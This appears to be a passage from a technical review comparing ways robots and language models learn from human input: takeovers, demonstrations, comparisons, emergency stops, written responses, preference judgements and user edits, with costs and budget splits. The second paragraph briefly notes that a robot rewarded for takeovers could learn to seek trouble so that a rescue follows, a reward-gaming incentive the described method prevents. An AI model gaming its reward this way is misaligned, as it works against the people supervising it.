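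The use of real people may not fully explain why the two studies disagree. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that copying also did relatively well with a simulated person who reacted to individual poor actions, much like the simulated people in the 2023 study. The tasks, the length of training and the details of each algorithm also differed.

Their own method treats the person's actions as suggestions worth trying. It gives the robot a bonus for actions taken during a takeover and copies them only weakly. A second set of Q-values, based only on the task's reward, stops the bonus from spreading to earlier steps. Otherwise, the robot could learn to get into trouble because a rescue would follow. The method did better than both copying and penalties when people supervised the simulated robots.

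A real two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. The new method succeeded in 50% of attempts after 17 takeovers, while a method that combined copying with the task's reward never succeeded, even after 36. Both methods used the person's actions, so the comparison shows the value of using advice cautiously. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats takeovers of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad examples.

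None of these studies gave the methods the same amount of human time. They limited the robot's steps instead, and a robot that learned faster needed fewer takeovers. They also didn't compare how much of each method's benefit remained when the person took over less often.

### Learning what the person wants

A robot can also use human input to work out the reward itself, then plan how to earn it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of input: demonstrations of a good route, comparisons of two routes, corrections of a route the robot took, and emergency stops. People use demonstrations and corrections to show the robot better behaviour, and comparisons and stops to judge behaviour.

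In a small grid with two kinds of cell, the researchers measured how many possible rewards remained consistent with the answers. They tested each kind of input with the same number of randomly chosen answers, from 1 to 20, and repeated the test 100 times. Demonstrations always left the fewest rewards, and even one demonstration ruled out most of them. Comparisons left far more at first, but nearly as few as demonstrations after 15 answers. Corrections and stops soon added little new information.

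The order changes when the number of answers is unlimited. Larian and colleagues proved that comparisons then leave fewer possible rewards than any of the other inputs, provided that some comparisons add information the other input cannot supply. A demonstration shows that one route is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point, but it does not rank those alternatives. Comparisons can eventually rank every route, even bad routes against each other.

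This supports the idea that scarce answers should show good behaviour, with some qualifications. A demonstration counts as one answer even though it contains a whole series of actions. Corrections also show better behaviour, yet they did worse than comparisons. The learner assumed that a demonstrated route was the best possible, but that a corrected route was only better than the robot's original one. The advantage of demonstrations therefore depends partly on this stronger assumption, which is risky when people make mistakes, and this test used only perfect answers.

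The input that reveals the most about the reward may not be the most useful for choosing actions. Suppose a robot can reach a door in three steps, one of them through mud, or in five dry steps. Each step costs one point and mud costs an extra m points, but the robot doesn't know m. If a person demonstrates the dry route, the robot learns that m is more than 2, which is enough to choose correctly here. Further answers might show that m is between 10 and 12, which would rule out many possible rewards but wouldn't change the robot's route. The exact value of m would matter only in other situations, such as when avoiding mud takes 11 extra steps.

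Larian and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a grid with lava. With randomly chosen answers, emergency stops led to better behaviour than comparisons, although stops had revealed less about the reward in the smaller grid. The stops usually came just before the robot entered lava, the worst mistake it could make. Two randomly chosen routes rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so comparing them often revealed little that mattered.

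Even after a robot has learned the reward, it must still search for a good route if it does not know how its surroundings work. The researchers avoided this search by calculating the best policy for each reward directly. Action advice can shorten the search, whereas a comparison of two routes may give no hint of how to reach the goal.

### Written responses and preferences for language models

Developers commonly train language models on two kinds of human input. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written responses. In preference fine-tuning, it learns from judgements of which of two responses is better. Writing a response resembles giving advice, and choosing between responses resembles giving feedback.

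In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of examples between supervised and preference fine-tuning. They completed more than 1,000 training runs on summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics, using up to 20,000 examples and models of up to 8 billion parameters. The preference fine-tuning mostly used direct preference optimization, which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely.

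With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only written responses worked best. With more, a mixture was better, often with about three preference judgements for each written response. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them written, worked as well as 20,000, three quarters of them written. The best mixture therefore shifts towards written responses as data becomes scarcer, which fits the claim about advice. But the experiments only compared mixtures at each budget and didn't measure how much of its benefit each type of input keeps as the budget shrinks.

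Preference judgements alone worked poorly, especially in mathematics. Untrained models often answered with a single word or phrase, and even after training on 10,000 judgements they did not reliably show their working in the required format. Replacing a tenth of the judgements with written responses solved this problem. The algorithm caused part of the difficulty because it penalises a model for moving far from its original behaviour. When Raghavendra and colleagues weakened this penalty, mathematics scores rose slightly.

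Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, found that the exact division of the annotation budget matters little when data is plentiful. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, with written responses making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, divisions scoring within 10% of the best covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks. The same broad pattern appeared when the second stage used reinforcement learning on newly generated responses.

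However, Wang and colleagues based these conclusions on budgets of at least 5,000 examples. With fewer examples, the results were noisy and more data sometimes made a model worse, so the threshold of 1,000 examples is only a rough guide. Small budgets matter most when human time is scarce, but they are also the hardest to study reliably.

### What each label costs

Counting examples treats a written response and a judgement as equally expensive. Raghavendra and colleagues collected the following prices per example:

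| Who supplies the label | Written response | Preference judgement |
|---|---|---|
| People, according to earlier studies | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.67 |
| GPT-4o, for school mathematics | $0.0023 | $0.0011 |

The prices paid for human work come from different projects, but they give little reason to assume that judging a response is much cheaper than writing one. Raghavendra and colleagues varied the relative price and found that training on written responses alone was best only when the budget was small or writing was much cheaper than judging. With a larger budget, spending more on judgements after some initial training on written responses usually worked better.

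Estimates of the price of a judgement also vary. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human preference example costs about $1.30, nearly twice the figure above. At that price, $1,000 buys about 770 examples. Examples that language models generated and judged cost one or two cents each.

### Where the language-model comparison breaks down

A written response is a full demonstration, like a complete route to the exit in a grid world rather than the single instruction "go right". A language model builds text from short pieces called tokens, so a 200-token response specifies 200 choices in a row. Choosing between two responses gives at most one bit of information, yet a budget measured in examples counts a written response and a comparison as one example each.

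People also usually write these responses before reinforcement learning begins, without seeing what the model would have done. Their text gives the model a better starting point, but it cannot help the model avoid a mistake during an attempt. The results therefore don't measure the value of advice given before an action.

A preference example contains the text of a better response, so it is not purely a judgement. Banerjee and colleagues used each example twice, first to train the model to imitate the preferred response and then to train it on the preference itself. A person who tells a robot "wrong" gives it no example to imitate.

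Users who edit a language model's response are reacting to something the model has just done, like a supervisor who takes over from a robot. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes two ways to learn from these edits. The model can imitate the edited text, or it can treat the edit as a preference for the new version over the old. Imitation works well if the edited response is close to the best one. Learning a preference requires only that the edit improved the response, so it is safer when a user corrects one mistake but leaves others.
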